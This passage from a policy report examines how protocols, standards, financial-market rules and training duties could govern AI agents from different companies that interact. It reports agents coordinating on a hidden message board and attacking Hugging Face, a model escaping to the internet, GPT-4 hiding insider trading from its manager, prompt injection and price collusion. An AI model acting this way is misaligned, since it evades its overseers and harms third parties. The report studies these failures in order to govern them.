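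### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data. An agent requests a list of tools from an MCP server, which returns a description of each tool and the fields it accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the fields, and the server sends back the result.

Z could offer its pricing service this way, as a tool with fields for the route, the weight and the class of service. Y's agent would interact only with the tool, possibly with no indication that another agent was producing the prices. A protocol designed for tools can therefore connect two agents without either company thinking of the result as a multi-agent system.

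Authorisation is optional in MCP. When a server uses it, the specification builds on OAuth and forbids the server from passing the caller's token to another service. A white paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with Tobin South as lead editor, still argues that protocols such as MCP have shown a need for clearer practice on authentication and authorisation.

### How compliant agents can still fail

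Suppose X's agent sends Y's agent the message "Move 12 tonnes of castings from the foundry to the plant, urgent." Y's agent takes "urgent" to mean the five-day service, enters that class in Z's pricing tool, receives a quote, makes the booking and marks the task "completed". An engineer checking these steps against the two protocols would find no error.

Agent2Agent offered ways to avoid the mistake. X's agent could have sent the delivery date as structured data, or Y's agent could have set the status to "input required" and asked for the date. The protocol required neither step, because it standardises how agents ask questions but lets their makers decide when to ask.

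The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a standards body formed in 1996, published a message language for software agents in 2002 that tried to standardise meaning as well. Each message could name its "ontology", the shared vocabulary the receiver should use to interpret it, and an agent that could not interpret a message could reply "not understood". This would have helped with "urgent" only if the freight industry had first agreed on a vocabulary. Y's agent went wrong by confidently interpreting the wording, so such an agreement may still be needed even though language models can interpret almost any wording.

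Agents can also exceed their authority without breaking a protocol. Suppose the manufacturer lets X's agent spend up to $5,000 on freight, and Y issues that agent a token to create bookings. The spending limit exists only in X's settings. If X's agent requests the fastest truck and Y's agent books one for $6,500, the booking exceeds the limit even though every token is valid and every message is in the right format.

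One remedy is to put the limit into the authorisation. A Japanese trade article, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, pointed to two technologies for this in August 2026. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, can state the details of a permission, such as a maximum price. Transaction Tokens carry the context of an authorisation along a chain of calls. But the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) designed Transaction Tokens for calls inside one trusted domain, such as a single company's systems, and the castings order passes through three domains. The IETF has separate work on carrying identity and authorisation from one domain to another.

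Collusion is harder for a protocol to prevent. One carrier's agent could send another's the message "We'll hold at $4,000 if you do." Authentication would confirm the agents' identities, and encryption would stop the manufacturer from reading the message. To reject the message, the protocol would have to interpret it, which messaging protocols aren't designed to do. The pricing agents in the experiments by Fish and colleagues didn't send each other messages, so a messaging protocol would not have affected them.

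A marketplace could require its members to use Agent2Agent and then monitor their messages for price-fixing. The protocol's common message format would make monitoring easier, but the ban on price-fixing would come from the marketplace's own rules.

### Identifying agents

A token proves that its holder has permission to do something, but it may not show which agent used it or on whose behalf. According to Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026), no single standard for agent identity had been ratified by mid-2026, though several efforts were converging.

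NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced a programme on AI agent standards in February 2026, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, help remove obstacles to compatible protocols, and research identity infrastructure for "secure human-agent and multi-agent interactions". The initiative is a programme of work, so companies have nothing to comply with yet. One of its aims is for agents to work together across the internet, so its scope extends beyond a single company.

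The same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked companies how they might identify agents in an "enterprise architecture" and what support they were seeing for MCP. It received more than 600 responses, which helped shape the ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a NIST blog post of 27 October.

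Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have an identity separate from those of the people and systems it works for, and a company should be able to trace it to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. An agent's permissions should not depend on what it decides to attempt. Its actions should be recorded in a log that it can't alter and that reveals any tampering.

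Several of the principles together guard against what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. Y's freight agent would be one if a false message led it to charge a stranger's shipment to the manufacturer's account. Y could reduce this risk by giving the agent access to one order at a time and having ordinary software, not the language model, decide whether each charge falls within that order.

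In the castings example, following the principles would produce a good record of who booked the truck and on whose behalf. The principles would help less with the delay, because Y's agent had permission to make the booking. NIST accepts that current standards don't fully meet all ten principles, and it plans demonstrations followed by a detailed practice guide.

NIST has also warned companies against relying on human approval as a substitute. According to @IT, the agency is concerned that people who receive constant requests will start to approve them without reading them. That danger should grow with the number of agents, since an orchestrator with twenty workers can generate far more requests than one agent alone. NIST cites the alternative of a "flight plan", in which a person approves a range of actions beforehand and the system stops any agent that goes outside that range.

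### Managing security

Companies that already use an established method to manage computer security will probably want to extend it to agents. One of the best known is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies have to use. An "overlay" adapts the catalogue to a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five proposed overlays, including one for multi-agent systems. NIST changed the project's name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

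NIST has published an annotated outline of its overlay for predictive AI, such as software that screens CVs, but the project page lists no draft of the multi-agent overlay. So far there is only a short description in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* of "multiple agents working in concert taking action to operate cooperatively". That description fits an orchestrator and its workers, but it fits X, Y and Z less well and hardly fits two rival carriers whose agents watch each other's prices. All five overlays are also meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and two agents can keep freight prices high without threatening any of these.

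The Australian Signals Directorate, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in other allied countries published broader guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, on 1 May 2026. It sorts the risks of agents into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies warn that unexpected or compromised behaviour in one component can spread through later steps and affect the entire system. They advise organisations to introduce agents gradually, limit them to low-risk tasks, and maintain strict privilege controls, strong identity management, continuous monitoring and human oversight.

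This advice is sensible for the manufacturer, which could let its purchasing agent order stationery for six months before trusting it with castings. But it is meant for the organisation that designs or runs the agents, and each organisation has to follow it separately, so four organisations could all follow it carefully and still define "urgent" in two different ways.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management standard that sets few requirements for what any particular AI system must do. An independent auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The standard includes 38 reference controls, and the organisation must justify any that it leaves out. One control covers logging events while an AI system is in use, and another covers how responsibilities are divided among the organisation and its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties.

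That second control applies across companies, and it would have helped if X had known about Y in advance, because they could have agreed who would confirm delivery dates and who would investigate a late shipment. But X's agent found Y's in a directory that afternoon, and a yearly audit of X's supplier contracts would not have included a supplier X had never heard of. None of the 38 controls specifically addresses interaction between agents. A related 2022 standard, ISO/IEC 22989, defines the term "AI agent" but sets no requirements for one.

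The European standards for the AI Act matter more in law, because a provider that follows them can be presumed to comply with the Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, but interaction between agents was not a separate subject. The standard on robustness should come closest to covering it, because Article 15 of the Act mentions interaction with other systems. Most of the standards are unfinished, and like the Act, they apply to one provider's system at a time.

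Chinese policy has encouraged companies to adopt agents. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target for agents and other new AI applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027. China's binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer generative AI services to the public responsible for the content those services produce. The rules can apply to an agent that serves the public, but neither the rules nor the plan specifies how companies' agents should deal with one another.

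### Testing agents together

Singapore has gone further than most governments on testing. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the authority updated it on 20 May with new practices and case studies, including some on multi-agent systems and third-party agents.

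The framework is voluntary. It advises organisations to test their agents individually and then together, because agents may compete with one another or spread the effects of an attack on one of them. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and agreeing on responsibilities with outside suppliers.

If the manufacturer had bought all three agents and connected them itself, this advice would probably have prevented the delay. A few trial orders marked "urgent" would have shown that such orders were arriving late. The advice is less useful when the agents first connect during a task, because the manufacturer can't run a trial with Y's agent before it knows that Y exists. X could test its agent with simulated freight agents that interpret common words in different ways. That would catch many misunderstandings, but it would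 catch this one only if X thought to test the word "urgent".

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners treat agent-specific evaluations as still to be developed, listing them among defences against future risks. They also recommend system-theoretic analysis, which engineers use to look for accidents in which every part works as designed and the harm comes from how the parts control or inform one another. An analyst would consider, for each instruction in the castings chain, what would happen if the receiver got it late, got it twice or understood it differently. The manufacturer could do much of this on paper without access to Y's software.

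None of the official guidance discussed here tells separate companies to test their agents together or sets a performance level that a group of agents must reach. Reid and colleagues say the controls they recommend depend on methods that are missing, including multi-agent evaluation.

### Responding to incidents

The most specific official advice about coordination between agents came three months after the Hugging Face attack. On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Under practice 1.2, an organisation should limit communication between agents to intended channels "to prevent unauthorized coordination". Under practice 1.4, it should also find and restrict other routes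 through which agents might communicate.

The agencies define a "control incident" as one or more agents taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A "near-miss" is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

Under these definitions, the OpenAI agents' message board was arguably an incident, and at least a near-miss, even before any agent entered Hugging Face's systems. The agencies encourage companies to share both incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, but companies may decline to share anything the law doesn't require them to report.

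The definition excludes some failures between companies. If Z's agent sends Y's agent a message with hidden instructions and Y's agent follows them, the agencies treat the action as instructed by an adversary, so Y would have a cybersecurity incident instead. The late castings would fall into neither category, since no agent broke a rule or was attacked. A company could adopt all ten practices and still have no procedure for a misunderstanding between two agents.

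National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, by lawyers at Epstein Becker Green, summarises what a company should do after an incident. The company should preserve time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs, pause similar agents and check whether they took part. Before restarting, it should close hidden communication channels and confirm that its stronger controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did. It should also notify the organisations whose systems the agents compromised, including any that the agents only passed through, and share timelines and transcripts with their incident responders.

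The lawyers expect these practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably. That seems likely for developers of the most capable agents, at whom the agencies aimed the practices, and less likely for a freight company. Singapore had already advised designers and deployers on the risks of agents in January, and the allied cybersecurity agencies had in May, so the lawyers are wrong to call the document the first government effort to do so.

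Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. He has a point, because a company in Hugging Face's position depends on the operator to discover what happened and tell it. The agencies recommend that operators set up a channel for reports from affected outsiders, but this helps only when the victim knows whose agents attacked it, and Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before it knew. Sharing transcripts still improves on the law, which gives victims no general right to see them without a lawsuit.

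NIST plans to revise its main document on incident response, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents. A second, which NIST has not yet committed to, would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions that may cause harm, which might include the late castings. Participants in the workshop behind the plan wanted clearer responsibilities across vendors and better access to evidence. NIST also intends to look at how companies should change their logging and share technical evidence.

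### The Australian controls

Reid and colleagues come closest to describing what a company can do about agents it doesn't control. They divide controls into those that prevent a failure, those that limit its consequences, and "foundational" ones, such as identity and logging, on which the others depend. Assurance activities check that all of these work. They don't prescribe a set of controls, because a failure that is tolerable in a tool for booking meetings may be intolerable in one that makes payments.

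Where one organisation governs every agent, it can borrow from the way it manages staff. It can give each agent only the permissions its role needs, separate duties so that the agent that places an order can't also approve it, and keep an audit trail. Reid and colleagues caution that the comparison with staff is imperfect, because agents can fail faster than a person can step in, and the threat of dismissal doesn't deter them. Automatic limits therefore have to replace some of the supervision a manager would provide in a human team.

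Under federated governance, the shared infrastructure can do some of this work. For example, a freight marketplace that enforces a message format could reject any order without a delivery date, which would have saved the manufacturer two days.

In open environments, a company mostly has to protect itself. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact*, a short official guide to the Australian research, advises companies to limit what their agents can reach inside the organisation and to use agreed standards for connecting to unknown agents. These measures do more to protect a company's data and money than to ensure that the task is done correctly, since an agent could still book the wrong truck even with very little access.

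Reid and colleagues point to gaps that neither individual organisations nor voluntary coalitions can close, especially in open environments, where they expect failures across whole populations of agents. The failures they examine include agents replicating, agents taking over shared infrastructure, and groups acquiring abilities that no member has and no principal approved. For example, 10,000 companies' purchasing agents might react to the same rumour of a shortage by ordering steel on the same morning. Each company would see one sensible order, and there would be no marketplace operator to slow the agents down. The researchers leave it to governments to decide whether to intervene.

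### Where standards exist and where they don't

Standards exist for discovery, message formats, tool access and basic authentication. Governments have also given advice on agents working together. Singapore recommends testing them together, and the American agencies recommend limiting how they communicate. For identity across companies, the parts exist but no single standard is generally accepted. No standard sets a joint test that separate companies must pass, or a common procedure for all the companies in a chain to combine their logs and investigate a failure.

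| Instrument and status | Identity | Logging | Joint testing | Shared incident response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (open protocol) | Agent cards and existing authentication methods | Numbered tasks, but no duty to keep records | No | No |
| Model Context Protocol (open protocol) | Optional, based on OAuth | Recommended for tool use | No | No |
| Booth, identity principles (October 2026) | Yes, traceable to whoever launched the agent | Yes, tamper-evident | No | No |
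| NIST, multi-agent overlay (proposed) | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, incident practices (October 2026) | Limits on access, but no identity scheme | Yes, tamper-resistant | Tests of the operator's own controls | Notice, timelines and transcripts for affected parties |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners (May 2026) | Yes | Continuous monitoring | Agent-specific evaluations still to develop | Sharing of threat intelligence |
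| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | No agent-specific control | Yes, event logs | No | Responsibilities agreed with known partners |
| European standards for the AI Act (mostly in development) | Not a separate subject | In development | Not a separate subject | No |
| Singapore's framework (updated May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for agents the organisation can test | Left to the organisation and its contracts |

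## How does financial regulation control trading programs that interact?

Programs owned by rival companies have traded with one another on financial exchanges for decades. The rules for these programs are binding, unlike the voluntary standards for AI agents. They apply to each company and to the exchange where the programs trade. Regulators wrote or tightened many of these rules after a market crash in 2010.

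### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

In *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), staff at two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed what happened. *The Flash Crash*, a later study in the Journal of Finance, quotes their description of the selling program. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the company had taken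 more than five hours to sell that many contracts in an earlier sale, when it used some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. These programs soon began reselling the contracts, often to one another. These trades added to the volume, so the selling program sped up even though few new buyers had arrived.

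FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the staffs' figures for the worst seconds. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At 9% of volume, those trades alone would have raised the selling program's target by about 2,400 contracts. Buy orders had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million.

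Arbitrage programs spread the fall to the stock market by buying the futures, which had become cheaper than the shares they track, and selling the shares. Many firms' systems paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and some firms stopped trading altogether. Few serious offers were left, so some orders matched placeholder quotes that nobody expected to be used, and a few large companies' shares briefly traded at a cent or at $100,000.

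At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. By 3 p.m. most shares were trading near their earlier prices. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash.

### Disagreement about the cause

Nugteren, following the regulators' staffs, describes how a single sell order set off reactions in other programs, none of which malfunctioned. The Chicago exchange objected that the sale was a legitimate hedge and made up less than 9% of trading while it lasted.

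High-frequency traders are also suspected of causing the crash. *The Flash Crash* found that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. On this view, they didn't cause the crash but made it worse by competing with the fund for the few remaining buyers.

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. Prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the imbalance that day, but he had switched off his program a few minutes before the steepest fall, so it is doubtful how much they mattered.

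The exchange's system paused trading because the price was about to move too far too fast. An exchange can define that condition in advance, so it did not need to know the cause before it paused trading.

### What each trading firm must do

The main EU law is MiFID II (*Directive 2014/65/EU*, 2014). Article 17 covers firms that trade by algorithm, and Article 48 covers exchanges. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets out the details for firms, and the British government's legislation site reproduces it under the heading *General organisational requirements*.

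Before a firm uses a program, it must test, away from live trading, that the program doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. It must also test that the program works correctly with the exchange's system for matching buyers and sellers. But the regulation doesn't require the firm to run its program with its rivals' programs. It deals with those programs' unpredictable behaviour mainly by limiting and monitoring what each program does.

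Every order must pass automatic checks before it reaches the exchange. Price collars block orders outside a set price range. Other limits cap the value and size of an order and the number of messages a firm may send. Another control disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

While a program is trading, the trader in charge and independent risk staff must monitor it in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. The firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". It must also know which algorithm and which trader or client are responsible for each order. Once a year, it must check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages from the previous six months. High-frequency traders must keep records of their orders for five years.

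A firm must also reconcile its trading logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other partners. Nobody in the castings example had such a duty. Trading logs are easier to compare than agents' messages because both sides record the same few facts, such as price, quantity and time.

Some clients trade through a broker's connection to the exchange. The broker must check their orders against its own limits, which the clients can't change, and must be able to stop those orders. If a client lets its own customers use the connection, the broker must be able to tell those customers' orders apart, but doesn't have to know who the customers are. This makes orders traceable through a chain of delegation without requiring every company to reveal its customers.

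According to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), a firm that buys its algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for these duties and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. The duties also apply when a trader approves each order, if an algorithm has set the order's price, timing or size. ESMA adds that AI-based trading is not currently on the AI Act's high-risk list, so most of the relevant duties come from financial law.

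### What the exchange must do

Unlike a single firm, an exchange can see everyone's orders. If a hundred firms each start a modest sale in the same minute, each may stay within its own limits, but the exchange can see that sellers far outnumber buyers.

Under Article 48, an exchange must have enough capacity for peak trading, require members to test their algorithms and provide an environment for the tests. It must be able to slow the flow of orders and limit a member's ratio of orders to completed trades. Members must mark algorithmic orders so that the exchange can identify the algorithm and the people responsible. Delegated Regulation 2017/584, which sets detailed rules for exchanges, requires an exchange to have its own price and size limits and its own means of cancelling a member's orders.

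The exchange must also be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp price movement. *Directive (EU) 2024/790* (2024) extended this requirement to emergencies and required exchanges to publish the circumstances that lead to a halt. If an exchange fails to act during disorderly trading, national authorities must be able to intervene. EU member states had until 29 September 2025 to put these changes into national law.

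Exchanges still choose their own thresholds. In its April 2025 report on revising Delegated Regulation 2017/584, ESMA proposes that exchanges normally use two kinds of limit. A static limit compares the current price with a fixed reference, such as the opening price, and can detect a gradual slide, while a dynamic limit compares it with a recent price and can detect a sudden jump. The revision will take effect only if the Commission adopts it.

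Article 17 has also changed. The version published by Better Regulation ties a trading firm's duty to maintain resilient systems to the EU's general rules on financial companies' computer systems.

### The American rules

The SEC adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. Before then, some clients' orders could reach an exchange under a broker's name without passing the broker's checks. The rule requires a broker that trades on an exchange, or gives clients access to one, to check orders before they reach the exchange. The broker must block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. It must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, with limited exceptions, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

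The rule would not have applied to the fund's sale, because the SEC regulates securities and the E-mini is a futures contract. An equivalent rule for futures might not have stopped the sale either, since the fund intended to sell 75,000 contracts and could presumably afford to.

American stock exchanges also have two kinds of circuit breaker. The first sets a price band for each share, based on its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If trading stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. The second stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall stops trading for the rest of the day. The Flash Crash in 2010 did not reach the lowest market-wide threshold at the time, which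 was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index.

### Have the rules worked?

The evidence on whether these rules work comes mostly from individual disruptions, because nobody can rerun the markets without the rules. In August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, accidentally activated old code that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company lost more than $460 million. The market access rule was already in force, but it hadn't led Knight to install a control that would have stopped the orders. It did give the SEC a clear basis for fining Knight $12 million for inadequate controls.

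In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion, but the rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Several European share indices fell for a few minutes. The trader had been able to dismiss an on-screen warning without reading all of it. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024.

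ESMA and national regulators then reviewed firms' controls across the EU. Most firms had them, but how they set and managed them was often inconsistent and "not always robust". ESMA now expects firms to have "hard blocks" that traders can't override on their own. It also expects firms to limit both the whole order and each slice, because a program can split a huge mistaken order into thousands of smaller ones that look normal.

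Trading halts have a mixed record. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, the American market-wide halt stopped trading on four days, and a review by exchanges and trading firms concluded it had worked as intended. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused individual securities almost 1,300 times. Many of these securities were funds whose value depends on the shares they hold, and pauses in some securities made others harder to price. China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, after critics said investors were rushing to sell before trading stopped.

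The rules have therefore done more to contain failures than to prevent them, and a badly chosen threshold can make matters worse.

### Which conditions hold for AI agents

Regulators can enforce these rules because they know who the participants are, the participants trade through a common venue and send messages in a standard form, and sudden price movements are a measurable sign of disorder. These conditions hold for AI agents only in some settings.

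| Condition | Inside one company | On a shared platform | On the open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified participants | Yes, if the company gives each agent an identity | Yes, if the operator requires it | Not reliably |
| Common venue | Yes, unless the agents find another channel | Yes, for dealings that stay on the platform | No |
| Standard messages | Yes, if the company sets a format | Yes, if the operator sets a format | Partly, since protocols standardise form but not meaning |
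| Measurable sign of disorder | The company must choose one | The operator must choose one | No common measure |

A single company can meet all four conditions, but it has to monitor the channel its agents use to coordinate. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not set up. If OpenAI had been counting messages between these supposedly isolated agents, it would have found more than a thousand, a clear sign of disorder.

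The operator of a shared platform is in much the same position as an exchange. A freight marketplace, for example, could identify every agent and pause one that suddenly made hundreds of bookings. Other problems are harder to detect in time. A share price can show trouble within seconds, but the castings were not late until Friday had passed. Two carriers' agents that kept prices steadily high would not trigger a circuit breaker.

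Agents can also use several platforms, so an operator might see only part of a problem. Financial regulators have struggled with this too. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* records that the CFTC and SEC staffs published preliminary findings 12 days after the Flash Crash, but did not publish their full report until 30 September. In 2012 the SEC ordered exchanges to build a consolidated record of orders across the American stock market, and brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. The EU is setting up a system for national authorities to share order data. A&O Shearman's *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Commission published a list of trading venues with significant cross-border business, which determines where the system will apply.

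Another advantage of exchanges is that they can often undo what the programs have done. They can cancel unfilled orders and, in exceptional cases, completed trades. A platform can't retrieve a confidential file that one agent has sent to another, and pausing a freight agent halfway through a job might leave the castings in a depot. Stopping a trading program suddenly can also cause harm, so the EU requires firms to be able to shut one down without creating disorder.

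Nobody on the open internet has the exchange's role. Y's agent can deal with any agent it finds, and no operator sees all those dealings or can exclude an agent that breaks the rules. Nugteren rightly treats the Flash Crash as a warning about programs that interact, but the pause that ended the E-mini's fall depended on an exchange that could halt all trading in it at once.

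## How could duties in training and testing be extended to coordination between agents?

An exchange can make trading programs pass a test before they connect, but nobody can do this for agents on the open internet. Lawmakers could act earlier, while developers are still training and testing agents. They could require developers to test agents together, train them to obey the law, accept duties before release, or justify a training run before continuing it.

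### Testing agents together

If a law required the developers of 20 leading models to test every combination, they would have to test 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), 1,140 groups of three (20 × 19 × 18 ÷ 6), and over a million combinations in total. A twenty-first model would add 20 pairs and 190 groups of three, and any update to an existing model would make its earlier test results less reliable.

Rare failures increase the amount of testing needed. If a pair of agents fails in one job out of 1,000, testers who run 100 jobs have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, they need about 3,000 runs without a failure. Testing all 190 pairs this way would take 570,000 runs for a single scenario.

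Nugteren therefore suggests testing agents in a range of situations instead of with every possible partner. She lists competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, and coordination with systems that have different objectives. Y could test its freight agent with a customer that asks for delivery by Friday but selects the five-day service, to see whether the agent detects the conflict. It could make two simulated customers compete for the last truck. It could also pay outside testers to build partners that Y's developers have never seen.

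Researchers can already measure some kinds of joint behaviour. Fish and colleagues measured how far pricing agents raised prices above the competitive level, and testers can count how often a group of agents finishes a job, overspends or uses a forbidden channel. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests show whether the barriers hold against agents trying to get past them, but not how often agents would try without being told to, and they cover only one company's agents. The rate of failure in ordinary use depends on which agents meet and what they are doing, so no laboratory test can measure it.

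Nugteren would divide the work by what each company can see. A model's developer would document how the model is known to interact with others and state where it had not tested this. The companies that build and deploy agents would do most of the testing, because they know where the agents will work. For agents from different companies, she proposes shared test environments, with pilot projects before anyone writes the method into a technical standard. A regulator could then inspect the test scenarios, the results and the statement of what remained untested. That statement would take little work to produce, and a buyer could use it to decide which tests it still had to run.

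Joint testing is worth requiring as a way to find common failures, provided that nobody treats a pass as proof that a combination of agents is safe. A developer could train its agents to do well on published test scenarios, and a pass would prove little about how they would behave with agents that nobody has built yet. Keeping some scenarios secret helps with the first problem but not the second. Financial regulators face the same difficulty with trading programs, so they also limit what each program can do once it is trading.

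### Training agents to obey the law

Developers could also train agents to refuse to take part in wrongdoing. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter argued for such "law-following AI" in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. They want developers to design agents that refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the principal, especially in high-stakes settings such as government.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates an argument based on the law on human agents. An employee whose boss tells her to forge an invoice can go to prison for doing it, so she has her own reason to refuse. Agency law developed on the assumption that agents would remain accountable in this way, and this accountability stops principals from profiting by pushing harm onto others. Nobody can prosecute an AI agent, so a principal who wanted to break the law could use AI agents that had no reason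 to refuse, unless their developers had trained them to.

*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) places such questions in an emerging field of research called legal alignment. According to a paper in that field, *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), laws written for people may miss actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful when AI systems take them at much greater speed or scale. One of the paper's examples is a large number of agents learning to get around the rules against market manipulation.

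An agent may also be unable to tell that it is part of an illegal plan. In the United States, investors acting as a group generally have to disclose their holding once it passes 5% of a listed company's shares. Suppose a fund's orchestrator tells four agents to buy 2% each, for four different accounts. No single purchase requires disclosure, but the fund breaks the law if it doesn't disclose the total of 8%.

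An agent that sees only its own order can't recognise this plan, however well it knows the law, but the orchestrator can because it divided the order. A developer could also train the other agents to ask what a purchase is for, although the orchestrator might give them a false answer. Human law similarly rarely punishes a clerk who unknowingly fills in one form of a fraud, and relies on punishing whoever planned it. With agents, no one may have planned a violation, because the orchestrator might have split the order only to get a better price.

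The problem is harder when the agents belong to different companies. Two rival carriers' agents could check whether their joint conduct was lawful only by telling each other their plans, but competition law forbids rivals from sharing pricing plans. Even complete knowledge of each other's plans would not prevent harm that the law permits. If two agents independently learn to keep freight prices high, for example, a law-following agent has no legal reason to stop.

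Experiments give some reason to doubt that agents will obey even clear laws. In 2023, Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated company. The model often traded on an inside tip, although it had been told that management disapproved, and then usually hid the real reason from its manager. GPT-4 is an old model, and the experiment gives no evidence about joint plans because it involved one agent and one plainly illegal act. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examines how framing, context and social signals affect compliance. The "GO" message in the Hugging Face attack suggests that social signals matter most for groups.

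A legal duty of this kind would fall mainly on the model's developer, which controls the training, and would apply before each release. The developer could show compliance by reporting how often its agents refuse in test cases where lawyers agree on the answer, including cases that split an illegal job into lawful parts. This could work for fraud or hacking, but it would work poorly for conduct that lawyers can't classify, because the agent would have to guess, and an agent that refused whenever it was unsure would be of little use.

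### Duties that begin with internal use

A duty that starts at release can start too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had revealed failures that OpenAI's existing evaluations missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access. On 20 September another model, still in training, used a network configuration flaw to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

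A law could start a developer's duties at any of three points.

| Trigger | Would it have covered the July attack? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Placing the model on the market | Probably not, because OpenAI had not released the main model | Training, testing and internal use |
| Training compute | Yes, if the research model passed the threshold | Large groups of smaller models |
| Access to external systems | Only if the trigger counts access that the developer did not intend | Harm inside the developer's own systems |

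Market placement is easy to verify because a company can hardly hide a public release. Companies' own rules sometimes depend on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies its risk assessments to externally released models. It applies them to internal models only in some cases, for risks from models getting around oversight.

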